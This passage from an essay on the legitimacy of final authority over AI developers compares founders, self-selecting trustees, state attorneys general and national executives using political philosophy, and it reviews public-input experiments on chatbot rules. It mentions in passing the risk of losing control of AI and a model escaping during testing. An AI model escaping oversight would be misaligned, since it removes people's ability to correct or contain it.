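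Anthropic's trust has weaker protection, since an 85% shareholder vote can reportedly abolish it. The limit on the founders' legal power lasts only until enough shareholders, probably including the founders themselves, want to end it. Hart's reply defeats Hobbes's claim that every limit needs a superior, but at a company it matters a great deal who can amend the limits.

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen also ended the chain of authority in a rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law*, he thought an act could create law only if a higher legal norm authorised it. That norm needs a higher one too, and the chain eventually reaches a first constitution that no earlier law authorised. Lawyers have to presuppose that people ought to follow this constitution, and Kelsen called this presupposition the basic norm.

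A vote by the OpenAI Foundation's directors is valid because it follows the bylaws. The bylaws are valid under Delaware's corporation statute, which is valid under the state's constitution, and all of them must be consistent with the US Constitution. No higher law gives the US Constitution its validity. Courts treat it as binding even though its drafters declared that nine states were enough to bring it into force, when the earlier Articles of Confederation allowed changes only if every state agreed.

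Kelsen thus agreed with Hobbes that the series must end, but ended it with a norm instead of a person. *Legal Validity and the Infinite Regress* points out other logical possibilities, such as a circle in which the first norm justifies the last, or a norm that justifies itself. Kelsen's answer concerns what makes a decision legally valid, so it helps explain why a court would uphold the Foundation's vote, but it doesn't identify anyone who could stop a launch on Friday.

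### The people as the end point

John Locke accepted that a legislature needs a superior and said it was the people. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), rulers hold their power on trust, and the people may remove them if they break it. He asked who decides whether they have broken it, and answered that the people do. If the rulers reject that judgment, the people can only "appeal to heaven", by which he meant fighting. He thought Hobbes's alternative was absurd, and compared it to people who fear polecats and foxes asking a lion to protect them.

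In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Constitutionalism*, Waluchow and Kyritsis (2023) suggest that Locke was defending political limits on rulers rather than strictly legal ones. If so, he may have been able to accept that the sovereign is above the law, since an angry public can restrain a government even if no court can.

A follower of Hobbes would ask who exactly the people are. Alexander-Davey takes up this complaint in *Constitutional Self-Government and Nationalism* and argues that Locke's idea of a community that exists before any government is too abstract without some form of national consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constitutionalism*, the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin agreed with Hobbes that a limited sovereign makes no more sense than a square circle. Austin placed sovereignty in the electorate. In a related objection,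 Hart replied that an electorate exists only because rules determine who may vote and how. If nearly every adult can vote, Austin's theory also implies that most of the population habitually obeys itself.

A people can be the final overseer only if some rule or institution lets it act. OpenAI has a duty to humanity, but humanity cannot vote or sue. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated on humanity's behalf, and only the voters of those states can replace them.

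It also matters which people are meant, since American voters can eventually punish an administration that takes a model offline, but users in other countries cannot. Hobbes discusses a similar case, Judea under Roman rule. Rome may have been a democracy for the Romans, but the people of Judea had no part in choosing their governors, so Hobbes considered it a monarchy of "one people, over another people".

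### Bodies that check one another

James Madison, one of the main drafters of the US Constitution, did not think written limits were enough. In *Federalist* No. 51 (1788) he proposed giving each branch the means and the motive to resist the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A president can veto a law, Congress can override the veto or remove the president, and neither is simply the other's superior. Madison still regarded the voters as the main control on government.

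He also wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing members of the others. He made an exception for judges, because people who hold their posts permanently soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found mutual checking on a much smaller scale. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes farmers who take turns drawing water from a shared canal. The farmer whose turn is ending would like to run over, and the next would like to start early, but both are there when the turn changes, so each can watch the other with almost no effort.

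Hurwicz notes that Ostrom and her colleagues James Walker and Roy Gardner disagreed with Hobbes about the need for an outside enforcer and stressed enforcement within the group. Governments still mattered, because Ostrom found that lasting schemes generally had a state that at least let the users make their own rules.

Delaware law requires both the board and the shareholders to approve changes to a company's charter, which is the kind of check Madison described. At Microsoft the two are largely separate, which weakens Hobbes's assumption that one side must be superior. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg elects the board and has most of the shareholder votes, so the same requirement barely restrains him. Having more than one body is therefore not enough to create an effective check, because one person may control them all.

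Hobbes's reply was that "powers divided mutually destroy each other". In chapter 29 he describes a state where an assembly controls taxes, one man commands, and new laws need the consent of both and of a third party. He thought such a state was really three factions. They might fail to agree on good laws, but the greater danger was that the government would run out of money, much as Charles I did when he quarrelled with Parliament.

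Anthropic's board could have deadlocked in 2026, when the trust had chosen only three of the board's six members. The charter apparently let the chief executive break most ties. This supports Hobbes to some extent, since a rule that prevents deadlock has to give somebody the final decision.

Deadlock can bring down a kingdom that can't pay its army, but a company whose overseers disagree about a new model can keep selling the old one. Dividing authority between two bodies makes a company more cautious only if launches wait when the bodies disagree. Disagreement delays a launch that needs both bodies' consent, but not one that goes ahead unless both object.

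The chapter *Locating Sovereignty in Systems of Divided and Limited Government* proposes a solution to Hobbes's dilemma. A complex system such as the American one may be stable if it is "determinately rule-governed", and whoever has the power to decide must also have the power to enforce the decision. OpenAI only partly meets that standard. It has not published a definition of safety, so the rules do not settle every dispute about when its directors must consider only the mission.

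### Who decides in an emergency

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi party in 1933, concluded that there must be an authority prior to the law. He reasoned that general rules often give no definite answer until someone interprets them, and that their content does not determine who that should be (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*). Hobbes had already warned that a crafty reader can give a law a meaning its maker never intended, and then "the interpreter becomes the legislator".

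Schmitt's *Political Theology* (1922) begins by defining the sovereign as the one who decides on the state of exception (Brännström, *Carl Schmitt's definition of sovereignty as authorized leadership*). On this view, a country can run for years without anyone noticing who is really in charge, until an emergency reveals the sovereign as the person who suspends the normal rules. Philosophy Now's *Carl Schmitt* describes the definition as a first step in Schmitt's critique of liberal faith in the rule of law.

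Events in Germany soon gave Schmitt's view some support. In July 1930 parliament cancelled a budget decree that President Hindenburg had issued under his emergency powers. Hindenburg dissolved parliament and issued the decree again. This fits Hobbes's claim that whoever can dissolve a parliament can also "control their controllings".

The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 looks like another case. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forced it within hours, and no court or legislature could have acted in time.

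Yet Lutnick claimed to be applying a statute, not suspending one. The president could have dismissed him, a court could have ruled against him on narrow grounds, and he withdrew the order himself after 18 days. In other emergencies, the courts have prevailed. President Truman seized most of America's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he had no power to do so, and he returned the mills.

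An emergency therefore shows who can act first, but others may later overrule that person. Acting first matters more for AI than for steel, because a court can return a seized mill to its owners but cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded. Schmitt is close to right about decisions that nobody can reverse, since whoever acts first on them is the final authority.

For other decisions, Hobbes and Schmitt both claim too much. Someone must have the final say on each decision by the time it has to be made, or the default will take effect. But different bodies can have the final say on a launch and on a change to the charter, and their authority can be limited.

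### Paying the last monitor

Economists have asked whether the last person in a chain of oversight could do the job properly without an overseer. In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz consider a team whose output does not show who worked hard, such as two men lifting cargo onto a truck. Someone should watch for slacking, but the watcher may slack too. They propose giving the watcher whatever money is left after everyone else has been paid, so that a careless watcher loses their own money. The watcher would also have the power to change the team's membership and the right to sell the position.

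Hobbes had defended monarchy in much the same way. He argued that a king's wealth comes from his subjects' wealth, so a king who impoverished them would also impoverish himself.

Giving one person final authority works best when that person also owns the company, because an owner loses money from careless decisions. Suppose a careless decision costs Meta $100 million. Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes but owns only about 13% of the company, so his share of the loss is about $13 million. If he used Meta's planned non-voting shares to give away half his stake, he would keep his votes and his share of the loss would fall to about $6.5 million. Musk owns nearly half of SpaceX, so he would bear much more of a similar loss there. But if a model harms people who cannot sue or stop buying, profits may not fall, and even a sole owner would have no financial reason to prevent the harm.

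Alchian and Demsetz argued that the final monitor will work hard if they keep the profits left after everyone else is paid. Anthropic's trust follows nearly the opposite principle, since its trustees cannot have a financial interest in the company. Alchian and Demsetz would worry that this gives the trustees less reason to work hard at overseeing it. But the profit motive weakens Hobbes's regress, in which each overseer needs another, only for harms that reduce the company's profits. For other harms, the last monitor still needs a conscience or another overseer.

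### When overseers can watch each other

Hurwicz thought some people would not behave corruptly themselves and had enough power or respect to restrain others. He called them "intervenors", but he did not want to rely on them. In his account, enforcement succeeds when breaking the rules is less attractive than following them. He did not require honesty to be the best choice regardless of what others do, because a normally law-abiding person may lose by staying honest if everyone else is cheating.

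Suppose an overseer can gain 10 by helping management hide a bad test result, and loses 50 if a second overseer reports it. She keeps the 10 either way. If the probability of a report is *p*, she can expect

10 − 50*p*

which is negative once *p* is above 20%. The second overseer does not have to be perfect, or to have an overseer above them. A one-in-four chance of a report would be enough.

That chance depends on whether the second overseer notices the problem, and on whether they report what they notice. The percentages below are invented.

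| Second overseer | Chance of noticing | Chance of reporting if they notice | Overall chance of a report | Expected gain from colluding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately appointed, with good access | 50% | 80% | 40% | −10 |
| Appointed by the same person as the first | 50% | 30% | 15% | +2.5 |
| Separately appointed, with poor access | 20% | 80% | 16% | +2 |

Overseers appointed by the same person may fall below 20% for several reasons. The appointer may prefer people who rarely make trouble. An overseer who wants another term will hesitate to embarrass whoever grants it. The two may also be friends, or get their information from the same executives and so miss the same things.

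Adding overseers helps only if they act independently. If two other overseers each independently have a 15% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one reports is about 28% (1 − 0.85²), and collusion is no longer worthwhile. If they all stay silent whenever whoever appointed them wants silence, the chance may remain at 15% however many there are.

The first overseer could also share the 10. If the second already knows about the collusion and would gain 4 by reporting it, a bribe of 5 buys silence and leaves both better off. The first can offer a large enough bribe unless reporting is worth more than 10 to the second. In Hurwicz's bribery case, the scheme ended when higher officials could advance their careers by exposing it.

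METR's position at Anthropic in 2026 resembled the last row of the table. Anthropic does not appoint METR's leaders, and METR criticised the company's evidence more than once, but it saw mostly what Anthropic showed it. If new permanent access raised METR's chance of noticing from 20% to 40%, the overall chance of a report would be 32%, and colluding would lose 6 on average. But Anthropic can still end the arrangement, which may make METR's staff less willing to report.

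Anthropic's structure contains a circle like the one Hurwicz imagined. The trustees can elect four of the seven directors, the board runs the company, and the company can sue trustees who neglect the trust's purpose, so the chain of oversight need not end with the trustees. But a majority of the directors who would decide whether to sue could owe their seats to the trustees. Madison would probably have wanted someone else to hold that right too. Some large, long-term shareholders do, but as investors they may be slow to sue trustees for caring too little about the public.

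## What would make final authority over AI developers legitimate

Legitimacy is the moral right to decide for others, including what risks they run. Overseers who watch one another may all stay honest and still lack it. Legitimacy differs from legal validity, which comes from following the rules, and from effective power, which comes from others cooperating. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, and the staff and Microsoft had the power to bring him back, but neither that legal right nor that power establishes who ought to have decided.

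Social scientists often call an authority legitimate if people believe it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Max Weber counted a regime as legitimate if people had faith in its authority, whether out of tradition, devotion to a leader or trust in its laws. A founder whom everyone admires would meet that standard, but most philosophers ask whether people's faith in an authority is justified.

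Many of them also require less than justice. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, point out that people disagree about what justice requires, so they could never agree to support an institution if each of them insisted that it be fully just. If an institution is legitimate, people who think it has made a mistake still have a reason not to obstruct it. When Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, the company could have thought he was wrong about the danger and still had a duty to comply, provided he had the standing to decide.

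### Whether AI companies govern anyone

It makes sense to ask whether Meta's authority is legitimate, even though Meta can't fine or imprison people. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Automatic Authorities* (2024) that automated systems can exercise power over people by largely determining what they may know, what they may have and which options they get. If a chatbot with a billion users won't discuss a subject, the effect is a little like that of a law against discussing it.

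In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), Lazar adds that anyone who governs in this way must meet the usual standards of legitimacy, and owes people enough information to check whether they do. Governments push companies into governing by penalising platforms that police copyright or harmful speech too little. In response, the platforms build tools that often remove too much.

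*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) objects that private companies now set norms for speech and access on a massive scale, often outside the institutions whose authority the public recognises. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) similarly questions the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote to give its Claude models values, and considers what a public version would need.

A company that releases a model also has power over people who never use it, because it can expose them to risk. Suppose a new model would speed up drug research but has a small chance of helping someone start an epidemic. The final say on its release could belong to any of four end points:

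- a founder with most of the votes, such as Mark Zuckerberg at Meta;
- trustees who choose their own successors, as at Anthropic;
- an elected state attorney general, such as those who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit;
- a national executive, such as the US president and the commerce secretary.

### Owners may decide within the law

The economist Milton Friedman argued in *A Friedman doctrine* (1970) that executives work for a company's owners and should do what the owners want, within the law and ethical custom. He thought an executive who cuts pollution further than the law or the owners' interests require is spending other people's money on a public purpose, which he compared to levying a tax. In his view, anyone who levies taxes and decides how to spend them is in effect a civil servant and should be selected through a political process.

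He did not object if the owners themselves wanted something other than profit. People may set up a corporation to run a hospital, and sole proprietors may spend their own money as they like. By this reasoning, Anthropic's trustees could delay a profitable model without taxing its investors, because those investors bought shares in a public benefit corporation and could read about the trust beforehand.

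Robert Nozick held that owning something means having the moral right to decide what happens to it, as long as you respect other people's rights (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*). Zuckerberg's control of Meta looks legitimate by this standard, because shareholders chose to buy their shares and could find out that he would outvote them.

People who might die in the epidemic never bought anything. Nozick accepted that someone may sometimes cross another person's boundaries without asking, if they compensate that person for the loss. But he thought no payment could make up for some injuries, such as death, and that generally allowing people to harm first and pay later would frighten many people who would never receive a payment.

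Suppose the model has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing an epidemic that kills a million people. If each life is worth $10 million, the expected harm is $100 million, which Meta could easily afford. But Meta would owe compensation only if the epidemic happened. It would then owe $10 trillion, far more than the company is worth, and the million people killed could not be compensated.

Friedman's comparison with taxation also counts against Zuckerberg. If Meta makes outsiders bear a risk to earn more, it takes something from them without their agreement, much as Friedman's socially minded executive does. By Friedman's reasoning, someone chosen through politics should decide how much risk the public bears.

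Defenders of owners' final authority can answer that the law already sets the limits, which is a good answer for pollution because detailed rules exist. It is weaker for frontier AI, because California's law mostly requires disclosure and lets the company decide whether to release a model. Friedman rejected the argument that executives should act on social problems because politics is slow, since people who make it have failed to persuade their fellow citizens. But he was discussing good works at shareholders' expense, which he likened to a tax, and a company does not tax anyone by declining to endanger strangers.

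Property rights give founders and trustees a strong claim over ordinary business decisions but a weak one over dangerous releases. They also support an attorney general who makes a charity keep to the purpose its donors paid for. A national executive may step in to protect people's rights, but Nozick thought a state that bans a moderately risky activity must sometimes compensate the people it disadvantages. Under that principle, the US government might have owed Anthropic compensation for the 18 days its models were offline.

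### Authority by agreement

John Locke held that adults are naturally free and that nobody may rule them without their consent. The philosopher A. John Simmons defends a modern version of this view. Anthropic's shareholders and employees have clearly consented to a good deal, and its users have accepted its terms and conditions. Lazar grants that such acceptance has some role in making private digital power legitimate, but the possible victims of an epidemic have not given any consent.

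Locke thought people could also consent tacitly, for instance by staying in a country. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) lists Simmons's conditions for tacit consent. Everyone must understand that the behaviour counts as consent, and it must be clear how and when to give it. Consenting must not be difficult, and the consequences of refusing must not be too harmful. If Meta announced a release two weeks ahead and treated the world's silence as agreement, the silence would fail the first condition, because few people would know that it counted as consent.

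Lea Brilmayer, a legal scholar, adds that the person asking for consent needs some standing to ask. If the chair of a board proposes a meeting and nobody objects, the members have agreed to it, but their silence would not count as agreement if a window washer made the same proposal.

Governments also have trouble showing that people have consented to their authority. David Hume argued that staying in a country doesn't show consent, comparing the citizen to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Robert Nozick also dismissed tacit consent as worthless. Most Americans never chose to be under their president's authority and can't easily leave it. Users in Kenya, who lost Anthropic's models in June 2026 along with everyone else, don't live in the United States, so they haven't consented even by staying.

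If authority requires real consent, hardly any government has authority. Many philosophers take this as a reason to reject the consent theory, but Simmons accepts the conclusion. He thinks a state can do enough good to be justified without having a right to its subjects' obedience.

David Estlund (2009) argues in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that refusing to consent to an authority does not free you from it if the refusal would be morally wrong. It would probably be wrong to refuse a fair and competent regulator the power to stop epidemics, but it is much harder to see why it would be wrong to refuse Zuckerberg that power.

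Of the four end points, California's attorney general has the clearest consent from the company, because OpenAI's nonprofit signed a memorandum with the state. OpenAI also agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6, but under pressure from the federal government. Philosophers disagree about whether such pressure cancels consent. A soldier who saves his life by promising to lay down his arms seems bound by that promise, but few people would say the same of a shopkeeper who promises to pay a gang.

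### Authority as a service

According to Joseph Raz, a person normally has authority over others if they would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by treating that person's instructions as binding than by working things out alone. The instructions then replace their own weighing of those reasons. Raz did not think authority needs consent.

Suppose an engineer is right about whether a model is safe 60% of the time, and a review committee is right 90% of the time. If she follows the committee, she acts rightly 90% of the time. If she overrules it whenever she disagrees, she acts rightly only 60% of the time, because she is always acting on her own view. She therefore benefits from the committee's better judgment only if she follows it even when she disagrees.

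A national executive can bind every American developer at once, which would remove Anthropic's objection to pausing alone and let each company act on the reasons it already has to slow down. A founder could not do anything like this, and an attorney general could do only a little, since most AI developers are not charities.

Raz's test depends on the reasons of the people under the authority. Zuckerberg probably knows more about Meta's models than any official, but he has reasons to launch them that a stranger at risk from an epidemic does not share. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, so their interests are closer to the stranger's. They know less about the models, though they can ask for information. An attorney general is well placed to judge whether a charity got a fair price, but not to judge a test for biological risk.

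Adriana Placani explains in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* that Raz also requires subjects to be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority meets the test, and she criticises this requirement. It would have been very hard to satisfy in June 2026, because Lutnick's evidence was secret and Anthropic's users could not judge whether he knew better than they did.

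A more basic worry is that giving you good advice doesn't give someone authority over you. You might save more for retirement by doing everything a particular adviser tells you, yet you would not wrong her by ignoring her. *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride 2011) recounts that Stephen Darwall published a counterexample to Raz's test in 2010 and that Raz replied that year. *The Problem of Authority*, Raz's own restatement, limits the test to matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for yourself, which surely include an epidemic but may not include your savings.

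### Whether expert trustees are entitled to rule

Estlund thinks it is a mistake, whatever the subject, to infer that people should have power because they have knowledge. He calls this the expert/boss fallacy and writes, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians sets out the reasoning he attacks in three claims: political questions have true answers, some people know more of them than others, and their knowledge justifies giving them authority over the rest. Estlund accepts the first two claims and rejects the third.

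Estlund's own test is that a justification for power must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, leaving out the crazy and the vicious. Even if Catholics are right about God, atheists can reasonably refuse to let Catholics rule them on that ground. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan published by Cato Unbound (2006), he made the same argument about economists. Educated people may share a trait that distorts their judgment and that nobody has thought to check for, and a reasonable citizen may worry about this without being able to name the trait.

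Anthropic's trustees are able people who may well choose better directors than voters would. But a reasonable person could suspect that people who have done well in large American institutions trust the managers of such institutions too much. More technical expertise would not remove this difficulty. The OpenAI Foundation has good reason to listen to Paul Christiano, who knows far more than most people about the risk of losing control of AI, but his knowledge does not by itself entitle him to decide how much of that risk everyone else should bear.

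Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that the acceptability test came close to assuming Estlund's democratic conclusion. He has a point, because the test's result depends heavily on who counts as reasonable. If someone who would give experts the last word on epidemics is reasonable, it is not obvious why other people's doubts should always override that view.

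Another defence of the trustees is that they don't make laws, and a board they elected could only withhold a product or allow its release. Withholding a model deprives outsiders of something they probably had no right to, while releasing a dangerous one exposes them to a risk they never accepted. Expert trustees therefore need less legitimacy to block a release than to approve one. This difference has limits, since delaying a model that finds new drugs could also lead to deaths.

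Estlund still thinks knowledge matters. A jury's verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, partly, he argues, because trials tend to get the facts right in a way that all reasonable people can recognise. A coin toss would be just as fair to the defendant, but nobody would feel bound by it. Trustees would come closer to a jury if they heard evidence from both sides, published their reasons and did not choose their own successors.

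Anne Jeffrey defends a limited kind of rule by expert institutions. She thinks it can respect citizens if the experts give them several workable options instead of a single order. For instance, expert testers could certify three sets of safeguards as adequate for the drug-research model and let an elected official choose one by weighing speed, cost and caution.

### An equal say

Supporters of democracy hold that no one's judgment or interests should count for more than anyone else's. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano argues that people who must live under the same rules will disagree about them, and that each person's view tends to favour their own interests and background. Giving everyone an equal vote treats them as equals in a way they can all see.

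Democratic theorists disagree about who should have a say in a decision. Robert Goodin argues in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that anybody whom the decision might affect should have one. Almost any decision might affect almost anyone, so he concludes that in principle nearly everybody should have a vote on nearly everything. Others would include only those whom a decision binds. Releasing an AI model binds nobody, so this narrower rule would give people outside the company no say in the release, even if it might kill them, while Goodin's rule would give them all a vote.

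Founders and trustees fail both versions. The attorneys general and the president do better because voters chose them, though mostly for reasons other than AI. Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *AGI and Democracy*, observe that more than 40 countries, with over 40% of the world's population, were due to hold elections in 2024, just after the biggest technology companies had declared they meant to build artificial general intelligence. None of those elections was a vote on whether the companies should build it.

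The hardest problem for the democratic view is that voters know very little about frontier models. They can, however, elect officials who consult experts, and vote those officials out if things go badly. Buchanan and Keohane accept this up to a point, but warn that with enough delegation the popular will has only a nominal effect. In June 2026, authority had passed from the voters of 2024 to President Trump and from him to Lutnick, who apparently relied on a warning from one of Anthropic's business partners. What voters wanted can have had very little influence on the result.

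### Freedom from domination

In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked, even if he never does. Pettit calls this domination, and says people escape it only if they have some control over the power that could be used against them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also holds that a state that imposes a just order in the wrong way is illegitimate. By the same reasoning, a founder who made only wise decisions about AI could still lack legitimate authority to make them.

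In *Private Government* (2017), Elizabeth Anderson argues that many American employers govern their workers, giving orders and punishing disobedience while the workers have no vote. OpenAI's old exit agreements, which forbade criticism of the company, are a good example.

Anderson rejects the usual objection that workers can leave, pointing out that Mussolini was still a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. OpenAI's staff did threaten to leave in 2023, when Microsoft had offered them jobs, but few workers ever have such an offer, and people at risk from a model cannot escape that risk by leaving.

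Critics such as Thomas Simpson have argued that Pettit asks for something impossible, because anyone strong enough to stop Zuckerberg from dominating others, including a large enough crowd of citizens, could dominate people too. Pettit's defenders can reply that a scattered crowd has no common will to impose until it organises, and that organised bodies can be made to share power and answer challenges.

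An attorney general's authority is the most legitimate on this account. To stop OpenAI from doing something, an attorney general has to persuade a judge in public, and OpenAI can respond. Anthropic's trustees cannot act alone either, because they choose only four of the seven directors and shareholders can reportedly abolish the trust. Lutnick gave Anthropic no hearing, so for that evening he had the power of a master, whatever his motives. At Meta, nobody can remove Zuckerberg without his agreement, and the people his decisions put at risk can challenge him only through the ordinary law.

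### A standard for institutions without an electorate

Buchanan and Keohane wrote about the legitimacy of bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which make global rules without a global electorate. They first reject three simpler standards. The consent of states is not enough, because many states are tyrannies and cannot pass on legitimacy they lack. The consent of democratic states is a better standard, but a poor democracy has little choice but to join the WTO, so its consent is not fully voluntary. Global democracy is not feasible, because the world has no common public debate and no institutions that could run a democracy on that scale.

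Their own standard has three parts. First, democratic states should continue to consent to the institution. Second, the institution should avoid serious injustice, provide benefits that no feasible alternative would, and broadly do what it claims to do. Third, it should give outsiders enough information to check all this and to challenge both its goals and the terms on which it is held accountable for them. An institution need not meet every condition in the second part, but meeting more of them strengthens its claim to legitimacy.

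The demand for information matters most in practice, because outsiders can rarely see whether a secretive institution is doing good, but they can see when it refuses to share information. Buchanan and Keohane compare such an institution to a used-car seller who won't let the buyer's mechanic look at the car, and they presume it illegitimate if it keeps refusing. They also expect openness to improve behaviour, since officials can't predict which scattered facts outsiders will put together. Not For Private Gain similarly combined facts from court testimony and public filings to rate OpenAI's promises.

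They do not think accountability alone is enough for legitimacy. They write that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its largest donor countries. Meta's directors are accountable to Zuckerberg, which is unhelpful in the same way.

The standard needs some adapting for AI developers because they are companies, not treaty bodies. Keohane later adapted it for places that lack both a strong government and a democratic public, so extending it to companies is plausible. One weakness is that a body can easily do what it claims to do if it claims very little. For example, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, so it can no longer break that promise. The third part of the standard partly corrects this by letting outsiders challenge a body's goals as well as its performance.

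By this standard, California's attorney general does fairly well. The memorandum with OpenAI is public, so anyone can compare it with what OpenAI does. Anthropic's trust has a good stated purpose and some independence, but Anthropic had not published the full trust agreement by late October 2026. Zuckerberg's votes defeated a proposal that Meta publish its voting results by share class. The US administration kept its testing framework and its reasons for the June letter secret. Some secrecy about dangerous capabilities is sensible, and Buchanan and Keohane treat openness as a strong presumption that good reasons can overcome. But publishing the names of the models that a framework covers would give almost no help to someone trying to build a weapon.

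### Where the accounts agree

| Account | Founder with most votes | Self-selecting trustees | State attorney general | National executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property and contract | Strong claim, except over risks to outsiders | Strong claim, because investors accepted them | Strong claim over a charity's purpose | May protect others' rights, sometimes at a price |
| Consent | From shareholders and staff | From the company and its investors | From OpenAI's nonprofit, in writing | Doubtful |
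| Service | Well informed, but with other interests | Fewer conflicts, less knowledge | Good on charities, poor on models | Can coordinate developers |
| Equal say | None | None | For the state's voters | For the country's voters |
| Non-domination | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Weak without reasons or a hearing |
| Buchanan and Keohane | Weak | Moderate | Fairly strong | Weak in June 2026 |

None of these accounts entitles a founder to decide alone how much danger strangers should face, not even Friedman's and Nozick's, which favor owners the most. Nor does any of them support unlimited authority. Under Raz's test, for example, a government could have legitimate authority to rule on epidemics but not to decide what a chatbot says about the president.

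The attorney general has the best overall record in the table but the least power. The office can make a charity keep to its purpose, but it has no similar power over Meta or Anthropic, and even at OpenAI it cannot withdraw a model without going to court. The national executive can stop any American developer within hours. It would have a much stronger claim to final authority if a statute required it to publish its reasons and provide a prompt hearing. That change would be much easier to make than giving an attorney general the staff and powers to oversee the whole industry.

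### People abroad

Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and Californians are about 0.5%. Delaware, whose attorney general acts on behalf of all humanity in overseeing OpenAI, has roughly a million people. An epidemic would spread beyond these borders.

A democratic government is supposed to serve its own people, so it tends to neglect foreigners even when its decisions affect them seriously. Buchanan and Keohane consider this a deep flaw in democracies as usually understood. Better elections in the United States would not fix it, and might make it worse if voters wanted AI's benefits at home and did not mind the risks elsewhere.

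Giving everyone in the world one vote would raise a different problem, because Thomas Christiano's argument for equal votes assumes that people have roughly equal stakes. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, points out that if people have equal votes but unequal stakes, Christiano must call the resulting law illegitimate. Christiano prefers fair agreements between democratic states. According to Lefkowitz, their advantage is that a state with little to gain can decline to join.

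Such agreements would suit some AI decisions better than others. The European Union can already take a model off its market, which gives Europeans a say over products sold to them, but it has no similar control over a model that escapes during testing in California. People in smaller or poorer countries have even less influence, unless their governments act together or a developer chooses to ask them.

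### Experiments in asking the public

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried asking the public. In 2023 Anthropic worked with a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, to let the public write rules for a chatbot. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), about 1,000 American adults took part, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. They used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements and can add their own.

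Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting rules and compared it with a baseline. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports that the publicly guided model showed less bias than the baseline across nine social dimensions and did as well on language and mathematics. On contentious subjects, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the baseline might refuse. The public's rules were usable, but this was a research project, and nothing obliged Anthropic to use them in its products. In 2024 the company said it had adopted one principle from the exercise for its Claude 3 models, on respect for disability rights.

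In 2023, OpenAI paid ten outside teams to test ways of gathering public views. OpenAI reported that some teams found people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, and that most teams had serious difficulty reaching people with poor internet access. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Believes the Public Should Have A Say in Steering Powerful AI*, the teams also found that opinions changed often enough to need collecting regularly. OpenAI then formed a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models.

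OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four answers to each and explained their choices. OpenAI compared these rankings with those of a model applying its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

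OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes, adopted several, postponed others and rejected the rest. Its internal reviewers made those decisions, and it did not check the final proposals with the participants. OpenAI acknowledged these limits and listed legitimacy among its concerns, because people may find a largely automated process hard to follow.

The sample was also small in each country outside the United States. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, which leaves an average of about 37 people for each of the other 18 countries. Even with a random sample of 37, a figure for one country could be off by about 16 percentage points either way, and this sample was not random because everyone had to read English.

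Participants in OpenAI's survey had less chance to influence one another than those in Anthropic's. OpenAI let them write their own criteria for a good answer but did not show these to other participants, whereas Anthropic used Polis, where participants could vote on one another's suggestions. This difference matters more if the purpose is to reach a common decision, as a jury does, than if it is only to learn what individuals prefer.

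In its account of its approach to the Model Spec, OpenAI described collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used". That is a large claim for a survey whose results the company may set aside. Raz might value the exercise as a source of information about people's reasons, but Goodin and Thomas Christiano would want the participants to have votes that counted. Both experiments asked only how a chatbot should behave, not whether to release a model or what risk of catastrophe would be acceptable.

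Public panels can have more influence than this. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens, chosen to reflect the population, heard evidence over several weekends and recommended changing the country's constitutional ban on abortion. Its recommendations were not binding, but parliament, which had agreed in advance to respond, put the question to a referendum in 2018. An AI developer could make a similar promise, for example to delay a high-risk release until a panel had heard from the developer's testers and critics, and to publish its reasons if it then went against the panel's advice.
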